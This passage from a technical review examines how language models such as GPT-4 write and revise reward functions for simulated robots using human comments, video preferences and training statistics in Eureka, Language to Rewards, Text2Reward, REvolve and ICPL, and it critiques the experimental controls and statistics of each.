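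If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But all 20 viewers watched the same two clips, so their agreement is evidence only about these two policies. More viewers would not show whether a second dialogue, with a different person or a different first reward, would end as well. *Hacking Reinforcement Learning with a Little Help from Humans (and LLMs)* similarly describes the Eureka test as a small, preliminary investigation in a single scenario. It is the republished version of the paper on ICPL, a later method in which people choose between videos.

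The comparison also doesn't show that comments are better feedback than statistics, because the two searches had different goals. The ordinary search aimed at speed, and nothing in it favored a gait that people like. In the dialogue, the person asked for upright running, and the students then judged how the humanoid looked, without being asked to reward speed. The result does support the claim that four comments were enough to add a goal that the task score left out.

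The value of commenting after each video is untested, because Ma and colleagues did not run the search with a fuller task description. The person could have included "run upright, with a natural gait" in the description before the first round. GPT-4 might then have written a good reward straight away, in which case the benefit would have come from stating the goal, not from watching the videos. The dialogue gives some evidence against this. GPT-4 knew after the first comment that it should produce running, but its next two attempts gave a duck walk and a hop, and the person could hardly have ruled out both in advance.

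The number of candidates also differed. The dialogue used five rewards, whereas one ordinary search tries 80, and if the baseline was the best of all five searches, it was chosen from 400. This would give the baseline a large advantage in a fair test of speed, but it could be a handicap in a test of looks, since the fastest of 400 candidates may well get its speed from an especially odd way of moving. A typical candidate from the same search might have done better with the students.

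The dialogue had one small advantage of its own, because someone had to decide when to stop. A person who stops once the humanoid looks good is selecting a result, even with only one candidate per round.

A cleaner experiment would have given both searches the same goal and number of candidates, put statistics in one prompt and comments in the other, and shown viewers the results of several searches of each kind. Three years later, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was the first of the works covered so far to compare whole methods with matched feedback and matched training budgets.

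### Starting from a reward that a person wrote

In a companion experiment, the human input came at the beginning. Ma and colleagues treated the benchmark's hand-written reward as the winner of Eureka's first round, after rearranging its code to return the reward's components separately and removing variables it didn't need. The search then ran as usual.

The researchers tried starting the search from the hand-written reward on several of the two-handed tasks, choosing some where that reward was good compared with Eureka's own and others where it was poor. On every task, this search did better than both the hand-written reward and the ordinary Eureka search. It also used slightly fewer candidates, since the one hand-written reward replaced the first 16.

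The kettle and throwing revisions described earlier, which raised success rates from 0.11 to 0.91 and from 0.33 to 0.64, come from this experiment.

Ma and colleagues hypothesize from these results that people generally know which variables matter for a task but are worse at turning them into a reward. For example, common sense is enough to know that the spout must be near the bucket, but deciding how to weight that distance relative to each finger's distance from a handle takes experience with reinforcement learning.

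The two printed revisions fit this well. The hand-written kettle reward uses the positions of the two handles, the spout and ten fingertips. GPT-4's revision uses the same positions and changes only the weights and the shape of the terms. In the throwing task, both versions use the position and rotation of the object and of its target. GPT-4 added no new information about the world in either case, yet the success rates rose a great deal.

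But the experiment is a weak test of how well people can write reward functions. It compares one reward per task, written by the benchmark's designers, with the best of 16 revisions chosen by task score. A person who could train 16 variations of a reward and keep the best might do as well as Eureka. The designers evidently did some searching by hand, because the benchmark's code for the reward for pushing two blocks still contains disabled earlier formulas, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of trial and error. But the designers probably tried far fewer versions than Eureka did.

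GPT-4's skill is also uncertain. The gain in the throwing task may have come from its mistake about rotation. A hand-written reward also has a working structure and rough weights, which may have helped the search as much as the choice of variables did. Ma and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving GPT-4 only the names of the variables that the designers used, but they didn't.

The humanoid dialogue offers some indirect support for the hypothesis. The person described the behaviour in words, and GPT-4 had to find the matching variables among 108 unlabelled numbers. It chose the wrong ones for the feet and probably for the legs too. In the kettle task, a person had already chosen the variables and given them names such as `kettle_spout_pos`, so GPT-4 only had to adjust the weight of each.

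## Language to Rewards and Text2Reward: corrections typed by people watching the robot

In Eureka's humanoid dialogue, GPT-4 interpreted the comments correctly but often chose the wrong numbers when turning them into code. Language to Rewards and Text2Reward, two other systems from 2023, made this step easier by giving the model named quantities to work with. Both also let a person watch the robot and type corrections, with no task score in the prompt.

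### Setting targets for a planner

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, limited GPT-4 to a fixed set of reward terms. Each term measures how far some quantity is from a target, and the reward adds them up:

$$R = -\sum_i w_i \, n(r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between the quantity and its target. If the torso's height $h$ should be 0.65 metres, then $r = h - 0.65$. The function $n$ turns the gap into a penalty that is zero at the target, and $w_i$ is the term's weight. The reward for a simulated four-legged robot had 20 terms, eight for the torso and three for each foot. The researchers chose default weights that gave the terms similar sizes, so GPT-4 mostly set the targets and switched off unneeded terms.

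GPT-4 did this in two steps. It first filled in a template that described the motion in plain English, with blanks for things like the height of the torso. Given a second prompt, it translated the description into function calls that set the targets. Without the description, GPT-4 made more mistakes. When the task was to open a drawer, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for bringing the robot's hand to the handle.

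A planner called MuJoCo MPC then simulates the near future, looks for the sequence of movements that would earn the most reward, carries out the start of it and plans again. Because this requires no training, the robot can respond to a new reward as soon as GPT-4 has written it.

In the main test, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rewards for each of 17 tasks and ran the planner 50 times with each reward. They report that the system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements. Two of the tasks included follow-up instructions, such as "Lift it even higher" after the robot had been told to lift a paw. The researchers fixed these instructions in advance rather than in response to what the robot did, so the two tasks test whether GPT-4 can build on an earlier request.

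### Teaching a robot to moonwalk

People did react to the robot in two demonstrations. In one, Yu and colleagues taught the four-legged robot to moonwalk on its hind legs. They first asked it to stand upright like a human. GPT-4 set suitable targets for the torso but also set a height of 0.65 metres for the front paws, which nobody had requested. Their second instruction was to leave the front paws to the controller.

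The third instruction asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4 made the torso move backwards and the feet swing backwards, which is just walking backwards. The person then explained that in a moonwalk the feet swing as if moving forwards, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

| Target | After instruction 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height and pitch | 0.65 m, 90° | same | same | same |
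| Front paws | 0.65 m high | free | free | free |
| Forward speed of the torso | stay in place | stay in place | −0.2 m/s | −0.5 m/s |
| Forward swing of the back feet | none | none | −0.2 m | +0.2 m |

GPT-4 had to change one sign to fix the feet. According to the prompt, a positive swing looks like a forward step and a negative swing looks like a backward step, so the person's description matched only one setting.

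In the other demonstration, a robot hand opened a drawer, put an apple inside, released it and closed the drawer. The person gave a separate instruction for each step, and GPT-4 replaced the reward each time. These instructions were successive commands more than corrections. The system can't express a reward that changes over time, so the person had to supply the order of the steps.

Yu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations. Their project page omits the request for speed from the last moonwalk instruction, so the published dialogues may be tidied versions of what people typed.

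### Waiting seconds or hours for a result

After each correction, the person waits only for GPT-4's replies before the robot changes how it moves. Yu and colleagues describe the planning as real-time. They don't report the total wait, but it was probably seconds.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained a new policy after every correction. On the benchmark used for its main interactive experiment, one training run took half an hour to ten hours, depending on the task. At that pace, the three follow-up instructions in the moonwalk dialogue would take 1.5 to 30 hours.

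The length of the wait affects which comments are worth making. "Lift it even higher" is a good instruction if the person can see the result at once and repeat the instruction if needed. With a ten-hour wait, naming a height would make more sense. A short wait also lets people correct one thing at a time, see what each correction did, and discover what they want. Few people would think to mention the front paws before seeing the robot hold them up. When each attempt takes hours, the person has to put every fault they notice into one comment, and if the robot then improves, it's hard to tell which part helped.

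The fast system gains its speed by limiting the choice of rewards. Yu and colleagues mention "walk gracefully" as a request that is hard to put into words, and none of the 20 terms measures grace. A plain sum of terms can also be too simple for a task with several stages. Xie and colleagues removed the if-else statements from expert-written rewards for six robot-arm tasks, leaving only a sum. These rewards did about as well as GPT-4's first attempts on the three easier tasks but failed on the three harder ones.

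### Named objects and error messages

In Text2Reward, GPT-4 writes the whole reward function in Python. Xie and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as the Eureka experiments, but gave it a short outline of the environment, written by an expert as Python classes, instead of an excerpt from the simulator's source code. For a task with two cubes, the outline includes `cubeA`, `cubeB` and the robot, along with functions such as `check_grasp`, which checks whether the robot is holding an object. If a person writes that the robot should let go of the cube, GPT-4 can use `check_grasp` to detect whether it has.

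The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from the gripper to the object. The "few-shot" version adds the instruction and reward code for a similar task as a worked example, which the "zero-shot" version leaves out.

Before training, the system runs the code and sends any error message back to GPT-4, which tries again until the code runs. This reduced the share of faulty programs from about 10% to almost none. When Xie and colleagues checked 100 programs of each kind by hand, the most common mistake was using an attribute from the wrong class, such as trying to read a cube's attribute from the robot. The check only catches programs that crash, so it would have missed Eureka's inverted spin penalty, which was valid code.

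Most of Text2Reward's results come from first attempts without human comments. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, these did about as well as the expert-written rewards or better. The interactive version adds a prompt that gives GPT-4 the previous code, a person's description of what the robot now does and their suggestion for improving it. The prompt ends with the instruction "Re-imagine which steps are missed or wrong." In their survey, Schoepp and colleagues list the language model in Text2Reward as writing and refining rewards. They list critiquing rewards as a role of the model in Eureka but not in Text2Reward, where a person did the critiquing.

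### Stacking one cube on another

The main interactive experiment used a task called Stack Cube, in which a robot arm has to pick up cube A, put it on cube B and let go, leaving cube A at rest. Xie and colleagues chose this task because GPT-4's first attempts didn't solve it reliably. They started from three zero-shot and three few-shot rewards and gave two rounds of feedback.

The researchers wrote the comments themselves. They looked only at what an ordinary user would see, the video and the learning curve, and not at the code. The learning curve showed the success rate during training, so their comments could still give GPT-4 information about the task score.

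With few-shot rewards, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% and training became faster. Zero-shot rewards improved less. Xie and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the quality of the first reward, but they show these results as curves and give no exact rates for the zero-shot group.

Text2Reward includes one full sequence of rewards and comments. The first policy stacked the cube but never let go of it, and the person wrote that the robot should release cube A after stacking it. The next policy succeeded only some of the time, and the person wrote, "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably."

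The printed code gives roughly these rewards per step:

| What the robot is doing | First reward | After comment 1 | After comment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cube, just short of the target | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Holding the cube at the target, in motion | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Holding the cube at the target, at rest | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Just let go, cube in motion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Let go, cube at rest on top | 5 | 10 | 10 |

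The first reward already favoured letting go over holding on, by 5 to 3. But if the robot let go while the cube was moving, its reward dropped to 1. Early in training, most releases probably went badly, so the robot may have learned to keep its grip.

After the first comment, GPT-4 doubled the reward for a finished stack and subtracted 3 when the robot was holding the cube at the target. It also added a bonus of 3 for letting go, but put it inside code that runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot could never receive the bonus.

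The new penalty also made the robot's reward drop from 3 to 0 as it moved the cube into the target area, and the reward recovered only when the cube came to rest. This may be why the policy succeeded only some of the time. The second revision apparently replaced the penalty, so the reward no longer dropped on the way to the target. The comments worked even though GPT-4 implemented them badly. In the second revision, for example, it again put a bonus for letting go of the cube where the robot couldn't receive it.

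The second comment is also an odd example of feedback from an ordinary user. Xie and colleagues present their method as suitable for people who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning, but such a person would be unlikely to ask for a "denser reward". The comment also doesn't describe anything the robot did wrong. A program could have written it after seeing that the success rate was between zero and one.

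### Repairing a reward or explaining an instruction

The original Stack Cube instruction already said that the gripper must not be holding the cube at the end, so the first comment added nothing to the goal. It helped by showing GPT-4 which part of the goal the robot had missed. This use of criticism is repair, in which the person has already stated the task and the comment points out where the robot failed at it.

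The other interactive experiment in Text2Reward used criticism to clarify an ambiguous instruction. The Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was supposed to lie down, but the instruction didn't specify which way up. The user watched the result and gave comments such as "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 then rewrote the reward. Xie and colleagues report that the new policy matched what the user wanted, but they give no success rate.

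The Ant had done what the instruction asked. In a separate test without feedback, Xie and colleagues judged that a policy trained from the same instruction lay down successfully in 98 of 100 runs. A task score based on the instruction alone would have given both orientations a full score, so the preference between them had to come from the person.

The comment about the Ant is ambiguous, because an Ant whose top is down also has its bottom up. But there were only two likely orientations and the person had rejected one, so GPT-4 could get the orientation right by switching to the other. A correction like this contains little more information than a preference comparison.

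The comments in the moonwalk dialogue also mostly clarify what the person wanted. The person removed a requirement that GPT-4 had invented, explained what a moonwalk is, and chose a speed. No comment dealt with a robot that had the right targets but failed to reach them. The humanoid dialogue in Eureka has both kinds of comment, since the person first made clear that the robot should run and then pointed out what was wrong with its gait.

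Xie and colleagues describe both uses as ways to handle instructions that leave something out. In one example, a user who wants a cabinet opened adds that the robot should use the handle, because pulling on the edge of the door could damage it. In another, "clean up the desk" becomes "pick up the items and store them in the drawer", which has the same goal but is easier to learn. The success rate on the original task would show whether the desk comment helped, but it could stay the same after the cabinet comment, so someone would have to check whether the robot used the handle.

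### How much could come from trying again

Neither paper has a control in which GPT-4 revised its rewards the same number of times without human text. In their main test, Yu and colleagues counted how many tasks the system could solve if it wrote several rewards and kept the best. They didn't do this for the dialogues, so GPT-4 might have found the right swing for the moonwalk on a second attempt without an explanation. The Ant is even easier to get right by luck, because a new reward only had to favour the other orientation.

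For Stack Cube, luck alone is a less likely explanation. Suppose that every newly written reward has the same chance $p$ of solving the task. If all three few-shot rewards failed at first and all three final ones succeeded, as the reported rise from zero to one suggests, the probability of that pattern would be

$$(1-p)^3 p^3 \le \frac{1}{64}$$

or at most 1.6%, whatever the value of $p$.

This calculation covers only rewards written from scratch. GPT-4 was revising code that already did part of the job, and had been prompted to look for missing or wrong steps. It might have noticed the problem with letting go by comparing the code with the instruction. The zero-shot rewards don't show whether it would have, because they also received human comments.

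A good control would keep the revision prompt but replace the person's text with the same sentence every time, such as "The task is not yet solved reliably; write a denser reward." This sentence is almost identical to what the person wrote in the second round of the printed sequence. The first round would be a better test because the person had seen a specific behavior, in which the robot stacked the cube and then held on to it.

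## REvolve and ICPL: human choices between videos, combined with text or statistics

In the Text2Reward and moonwalk experiments, a person commented on one robot at a time, so nobody had to choose between several rewards. A larger search requires that choice in every round. Eureka used the task score to choose, but some tasks have no good score. For example, a simulated car can stay on the road at the right speed and still drive in a way that would alarm its passengers, and it's hard to write a formula that distinguishes this from good driving.

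People can usually tell which of two drives they prefer, even if they couldn't write a reward function that captures the preference. Their choices can therefore rank reward functions when no task score exists. But a choice alone doesn't explain why the person made it. Picking the best and worst of six videos gives one of 30 possible answers, without showing whether the steering influenced the choice.

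REvolve and ICPL both rank reward functions by human choices between videos. Because these choices don't include reasons, both methods add other information to the prompt. REvolve adds training statistics and short remarks from the people who made the choices, and ICPL adds statistics and a history of the search.

### A population of rewards

*REvolve* criticises Eureka for keeping only one reward per round. A reward with an excellent speed component and a useless steering component may lose to a mediocre one, and the good component is then discarded. REvolve keeps many rewards at once, like the genetic programming that Niekum and colleagues used in 2010, but its edits come from a language model rather than a random process.

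GPT-4 Turbo first writes 16 rewards. REvolve trains a policy with each and scatters the rewards at random over 13 sub-populations, called islands. To make a new reward, the program first chooses between two operations, mutation and crossover, with equal probability. It then picks an island, favouring those with higher average ratings, and takes the parent rewards from there:

- In a mutation, GPT-4 receives one parent reward and changes a single component.
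- In a crossover, GPT-4 receives two parents from the same island and combines their best components.

A search runs for seven generations, each producing 16 new rewards. A new reward joins its island if its rating is at least the island's average. The researchers chose the average rather than the maximum to keep the population varied. Rewards occasionally move between islands.

On the driving task, the researchers tried each operation alone. Crossover did better than mutation, and using both did best.

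Some settings look odd. With 16 rewards spread over 13 islands, on average only four or five islands start with the two parents a crossover needs. The program also weights its choice of parents by their ratings, which all lie around 1,500. If the weights are proportional to the ratings, a reward rated 1,586 is only 14% more likely to become a parent than one rated 1,397. The program would then favor higher-rated parents only slightly, and most of the selection would happen when it decides whether to add a new reward to its island.

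### Turning votes into ratings

To rate the policies, people watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one or declare a tie. REvolve converts these votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every policy starts at 1,500. Before a vote between policies $A$ and $B$, the system calculates the score it expects for $A$ from their ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$:

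$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

After the vote, it moves the rating towards the result:

$$\sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if $A$ won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost.

Suppose a new policy rated 1,500 is compared with an established one rated 1,600. The new policy's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{0.25}) \approx 0.36$. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.64 \approx 20.5$ points and rises to 1,520.5, while the established policy falls to 1,579.5. If it loses, it drops only 11.5 points, to 1,488.5, because its expected score was already low. If they tie, it rises to 1,504.5.

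REvolve uses votes rather than marks out of ten because people's standards shift. The same car might earn an eight in the first generation, when most cars crash, and a four in the last. With votes, REvolve can pair a new policy with an old one and keep using the earlier votes.

Ten people each voted on 20 pairs of videos per generation, for a total of 1,400 votes over a full search. If they watched the videos one after another, viewing alone took them roughly 23 to 31 hours combined. Most of the waiting was for training, which took about 50 hours per generation on the driving task, or roughly two weeks per search.

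### Remarks made by ticking boxes

For each pair, the voters also ticked boxes to mark what the driving did well and what needed improvement, and a template turned the ticks into text for GPT-4. In one example from the paper, the text lists collision avoidance, lane keeping, steady speed and turns as strengths, and smooth steering as needing improvement.

REvolve's checkboxes convey much less than the comments in Eureka's humanoid dialogue. A voter can't report that the car swerves only after overtaking, or suggest a fix. The boxes correspond closely to the usual components of a driving reward, so a tick mostly indicates which component GPT-4 should edit.

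In the example, GPT-4 edited the smoothness bonus. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the last four steering commands and $T$ for a temperature, it made this change:

$$e^{-T\,(s/0.1)} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-T\,(s/0.1)^2}$$

GPT-4 explained that the new version would be gentler on small corrections and harsher on erratic steering, and the formula does that. With $T = 1$, the bonus falls from 0.14 to 0.02 for a car with $s = 0.2$, but rises from 0.61 to 0.78 for a car with $s = 0.05$, so the edit penalizes a slight wobble less. Whether that was the right response depends on how badly the car was steering, which a ticked box doesn't show.

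GPT-4 also receives each parent's rating and the maximum, mean and minimum of every reward component during training. The mutation prompt includes Eureka's advice on components whose values barely change. The human version of REvolve therefore combines these statistics with a ranking from votes and a few labels from people.

### People compared with an automated score

The researchers tested REvolve on driving, human-like running with a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. They also built REvolve Auto, which uses no human feedback. It ranks rewards by a hand-written task score and leaves the remarks out of the prompt. They ran two versions of Eureka as well, one with human votes and remarks and one with the automated score. Each search produced the same number of rewards, and each method had only two runs.

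For a final comparison, a fresh group of people voted on the best policy from each method:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person driving the simulated car | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

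Human feedback raised the rating in every case, by 46 to 72 points with REvolve's search and by 79 to 123 points with Eureka's. REvolve's search also beat Eureka's in every case. Small gaps are weak evidence, since one vote between two equally rated policies moves them 32 points apart. REvolve's car is 11 points behind the human driver, so a single vote could have reversed their order.

The policies that people had helped to select also did better on the automated score, which is more surprising than the preference for them. REvolve Auto used that score to select its rewards, but its best driving reward reached 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the best reward from the human version. The average humanoid speeds were 4.71 for REvolve Auto and 5.67 for the human version, and the door scores were 0.64 and 0.81.

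*REvolve* attributes this to the greater detail of human feedback. The votes alone could also explain it, because two of the automated scores give every failure zero. The humanoid's score is its average speed if it stays up for all 1,000 steps and zero if it falls earlier, so falling at step 950 scores the same as falling at once. A hand that fails to open the door also scores zero. A person watching the videos can see which failure came closer to success and keep that reward function for the next generation. The driving score is more gradual, and the human version's lead was smallest on that task.

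No experiment in the paper shows how much the remarks contributed. REvolve Auto both replaces REvolve's votes with a score and removes the remarks, and the two versions of Eureka differ in the same way. The paper describes the component statistics as the automated substitute for human feedback, but its prompts include them in both versions of REvolve, so they don't explain the difference between the two. A run with votes but no remarks would have isolated the effect of the remarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* doesn't fill this gap, because it runs only the automated variant.

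### A fault that the voters couldn't see

The highest-scoring driving reward from the human version seems to contain a mistake that neither votes nor ticked boxes would reveal. The target speed in the task description was between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second. As printed in the paper, the speed component is between 0.24 and 0.48 inside that range and 1.76 outside it, because it uses a function that decreases with good driving when it should increase.

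The code also caps the total at 1. A car travelling at 8.5 metres per second therefore receives the maximum reward wherever it is on the road, as long as it doesn't hit anything. If the researchers trained with the code as printed, the car mostly learned from the reward to keep moving and avoid collisions. Speeds from 8.0 to 11.5 all count as perfect in the task score, and few people could tell 8.5 from 9 in a video.

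The researchers also used this reward to train cars in two new environments. In the one with heavier traffic, the car lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 99 under Eureka's reward and 71 under the expert's. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps. The researchers suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward might not fix.

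In that environment, REvolve's car had a task score of 0.68 and the human driver had 0.75. A score that puts them this close is a poor guide to safe driving, which supports asking people. But a 30-second clip has a similar weakness, because it shows how a car drives but may end before the crash.

### The best and worst of six

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) requires much less of the people involved. (This is a different group from the Yu and colleagues who built Language to Rewards.) In ICPL, short for in-context preference learning, the language model learns what a person prefers from examples in its prompt.

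In each of five rounds, the model writes six reward functions that run without errors, and the system trains a policy with each. One person watches a video of each policy and types the numbers of the best and the worst. The next prompt contains the code of both reward functions, labelled as a good and a bad example, with an instruction to build on the good one. The person gives no reason for the choice, and the model receives no task score.

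The prompt makes up for this with three kinds of automated feedback:

1. The values of each component during training, for both the good and the bad reward.
2. A description of how each round's good reward differs from the previous one, written by a second language model.
3. The training traces of all the earlier good rewards, which show how their components developed.

The prompt also repeats Eureka's advice on flat and oversized components. ICPL shows the model a record of what the person has liked so far and how the code has changed, whereas Eureka shows it only the latest winner.

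### Savings in human effort

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with standard preference learning, which doesn't use a language model. There, a neural network learns to predict rewards from many votes between recorded runs. If $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ is the total reward it predicts for a run $\sigma$, then its predicted chance that a person prefers run 1 to run 0 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}$$

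This has the same form as Elo's expected score. But Elo rates only a few dozen policies, while the network has to learn how good every situation is, starting with no knowledge of the task.

To compare the effort, Yu and colleagues counted pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds plus a final choice among the five winners make

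$$5 \times (5 + 4) + 4 = 49$$

Yu and colleagues tested three standard methods (PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF) with 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 comparisons on the nine Isaac Gym tasks from the Eureka experiments. All methods solved the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat every standard method, even those given 15,000. On the humanoid task, ICPL scored 9.23 and the best standard method 6.16. They claim that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons, and these results suggest the factor could be over 300.

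Most of the saving probably comes from giving GPT-4 the task description and part of the simulator's code, so it didn't have to learn from comparisons that the humanoid should run fast. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 30 rewards without feedback and kept the best one for each task. On all seven tasks, it beat all three standard methods, even when they used 15,000 comparisons. Finding the best of 30 videos takes 29 comparisons, so a person could have gotten most of the benefit without any preference learning.

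The standard methods also ran under less than ideal conditions. They normally learn from short segments of equal length, but here they learned from whole episodes because episodes in these tasks vary in length. Yu and colleagues also left out SURF's data augmentation.

### Simulated choices and the format of the feedback

No person took part in these experiments. In each round, the program marked the reward with the highest task score as good and the one with the lowest as bad. GPT-4 received the labels but not the scores. The simulated choices contained no mistakes and were always based on the same measure that Yu and colleagues used to report the results.

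The simulated runs therefore test the format of the feedback. They show what a model can do with some statistics, a history, and "good" and "bad" labels that are always right. They don't show whether people choose well or whether their choices capture something that a task score leaves out.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with a version of Eureka that generated six rewards per round and used the same selection by task score, but also included the score in its prompt. ICPL did somewhat better on the four-legged Ant (12.04 against 10.86) and the ShadowHand (13.23 against 11.53), and the two were close on the other tasks. When the task score was already used to pick the winner, showing it to the model seems to have added little that labels and a history couldn't supply.

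Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Each figure below is the best task score from five searches, with the standard deviation across the five in brackets. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero for the quadcopter and for Anymal, a robot dog.

| Task | Full prompt | No traces | No traces or differences | No traces, differences or bad example | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
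| Quadcopter | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.034 (0.05) | −0.022 (0.14) | −0.014 (0.03) | −0.041 (0.32) |
| Anymal | −0.007 (0.35) | −0.387 (0.26) | −0.009 (0.38) | −0.014 (0.42) | −0.016 (0.50) |
| Ant | 12.04 (1.69) | 10.50 (0.45) | 10.53 (0.39) | 11.97 (0.71) | 9.35 (2.34) |
| Humanoid | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.34 (0.60) | 9.42 (2.10) | 8.21 (2.88) | 8.31 (1.63) |
| Cabinet | 1.00 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.25) | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.51 (0.06) | 1.00 (0.22) |
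| ShadowHand | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.77 (2.30) | 11.63 (1.25) | 13.66 (1.83) | 9.48 (2.44) |
| AllegroHand | 25.03 (3.72) | 25.64 (9.46) | 23.74 (8.80) | 25.39 (3.42) | 23.88 (7.91) |

Yu and colleagues point out that the full prompt is among the top two on eight of the nine tasks and conclude that most of its parts are useful. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that something in the feedback probably helps. The full prompt beat having no feedback on six of these seven tasks and tied on the cabinet, with the clearest gains on Ant and the ShadowHand.

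It's much less clear which part of the prompt helps. Without traces, differences or the bad example, the model still did better than with the full prompt on three of the seven tasks, and almost as well on Ant. On the ShadowHand, the score fell when Yu and colleagues removed the traces, then rose as they also removed the differences and the bad example. Removing a useful part shouldn't raise the score, and random variation between searches is a simpler explanation. Reporting the best of five searches makes the comparison even more sensitive to luck.

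Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt cumulatively. The traces were the only part removed on its own, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the differences or the bad example. Every version with feedback kept the winning code and its component values. With everything else removed, the prompt was close to Eureka's prompt without the task score, and it performed about as well as Eureka on most tasks. The model never received the human choices without the statistics, so the experiments don't measure how well the choices would work alone.

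One of the simulated searches shows how a model can keep an unsuitable term when it is told which reward won but not why. GPT-4's first reward for the humanoid had terms for speed, for staying near a target of 5 metres per second, and for gentle movements. The task was to run as fast as possible, so the target did not belong in the reward. Over four rounds, GPT-4 raised the weight of speed from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered the weight of the target from 0.25 to 0.1. The score rose from 5.80 to 8.13, but the target was still there in the fifth round, although a person who read the code could have had it removed with one sentence of feedback.

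### Real people making the choices

Yu and colleagues repeated five of the tasks with volunteers who had no experience of them. They left out three tasks that the model could solve without feedback. They also left out Anymal, a robot dog that has to follow random commands about its speed and direction. The videos don't show these commands, so viewers can't judge whether the robot is obeying them.

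The volunteers' searches reached 11.14 on Ant, 8.39 on the humanoid, 10.74 on the ShadowHand and 24.13 on the AllegroHand, all slightly lower than with simulated choices. On the quadcopter, human and simulated choices gave about equal results. The volunteers' results were better than those from 30 rewards written without feedback on all five tasks, but only by about 1% on the humanoid and AllegroHand. Yu and colleagues count only three of these as improvements.

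Even those three are uncertain evidence that the volunteers' choices helped. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, but the scores for rewards without feedback come from the simulated experiments, which used the older GPT-4. GPT-4o might have written better rewards than GPT-4 even without feedback.

The paper follows one volunteer through a search for a humanoid robot's reward function. In the first round, the six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94 on the task. The volunteer first rejected the two robots that mostly spun around, then judged the others by how quickly they left the picture. Because the two fastest ran in slightly different directions, the volunteer picked the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. The volunteer chose the second best again in the fourth round, but the chosen policies still improved from 4.52 to 6.98 over the search.

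The search could tolerate these mistakes because the volunteer reliably avoided the bad policies, and a good second choice is nearly as useful a starting point as the best. REvolve is better protected against such errors because ten people vote in each generation. ICPL relies on one person but needs only two choices per round.

The rewards from this search contain a mistake that lasted through all five rounds. GPT-4o wanted to penalise strong joint forces, extreme poses and large motor commands. For each of these, it calculated a value of the form

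$$p = e^{-x/T}$$

and subtracted it from the reward, where $x$ is the amount of force, for example. But $p$ is largest when the force is zero and shrinks as the force grows, so the reward penalised the gentlest movements most. The three terms together could never change the reward by more than 0.06 per step, so they did little harm.

GPT-4o did try to fix the penalties. In the second round, it lowered their temperatures "to make it more significant", and in the third it raised them again "to try to make it effective". Eureka's rule for flat components recommends this kind of change. The statistics evidently prompted both edits, but they couldn't show that the sign was wrong. Neither could the volunteer's choices, which conveyed only that this humanoid ran better than the other five.

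### Jumping like a person

Yu and colleagues also tested a task that had no score, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". The model often produced what they call a leg-lift jump, in which the humanoid raises one leg and pushes off with the other. This gets the humanoid off the ground, so it would pass if jumps were scored by height.

In the first round of one search, the volunteer passed over the leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. The volunteer's first choice kept a policy that a height score would have discarded.

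Yu and colleagues then showed 20 other people this jump and the best jump the model had produced without feedback. Seventeen preferred the jump from the volunteer's search. If viewers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

This is a fairer test than Eureka's vote on the running humanoid, where only the search with human comments aimed at a natural gait. Both searches here had the same description, including the request to jump like a real human, and a person picked the winner in both. The search without feedback even had more attempts, with five batches of 36 rewards. But as in the Eureka vote, all the viewers compared the same two clips, and Yu and colleagues give no success rate over repeated searches.

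The model probably didn't work out what the volunteer liked. The reward functions from this search kept the same four terms from the first round to the fifth, and mainly their temperatures changed. The terms rewarded upward movement, staying in place, low force on the feet and leg joint angles near zero. None rewarded bending the knees, and in the first four rounds the last term was highest when the knee and ankle angles averaged zero. The human-like jump may have come mostly from the volunteer picking it out of a varied batch.

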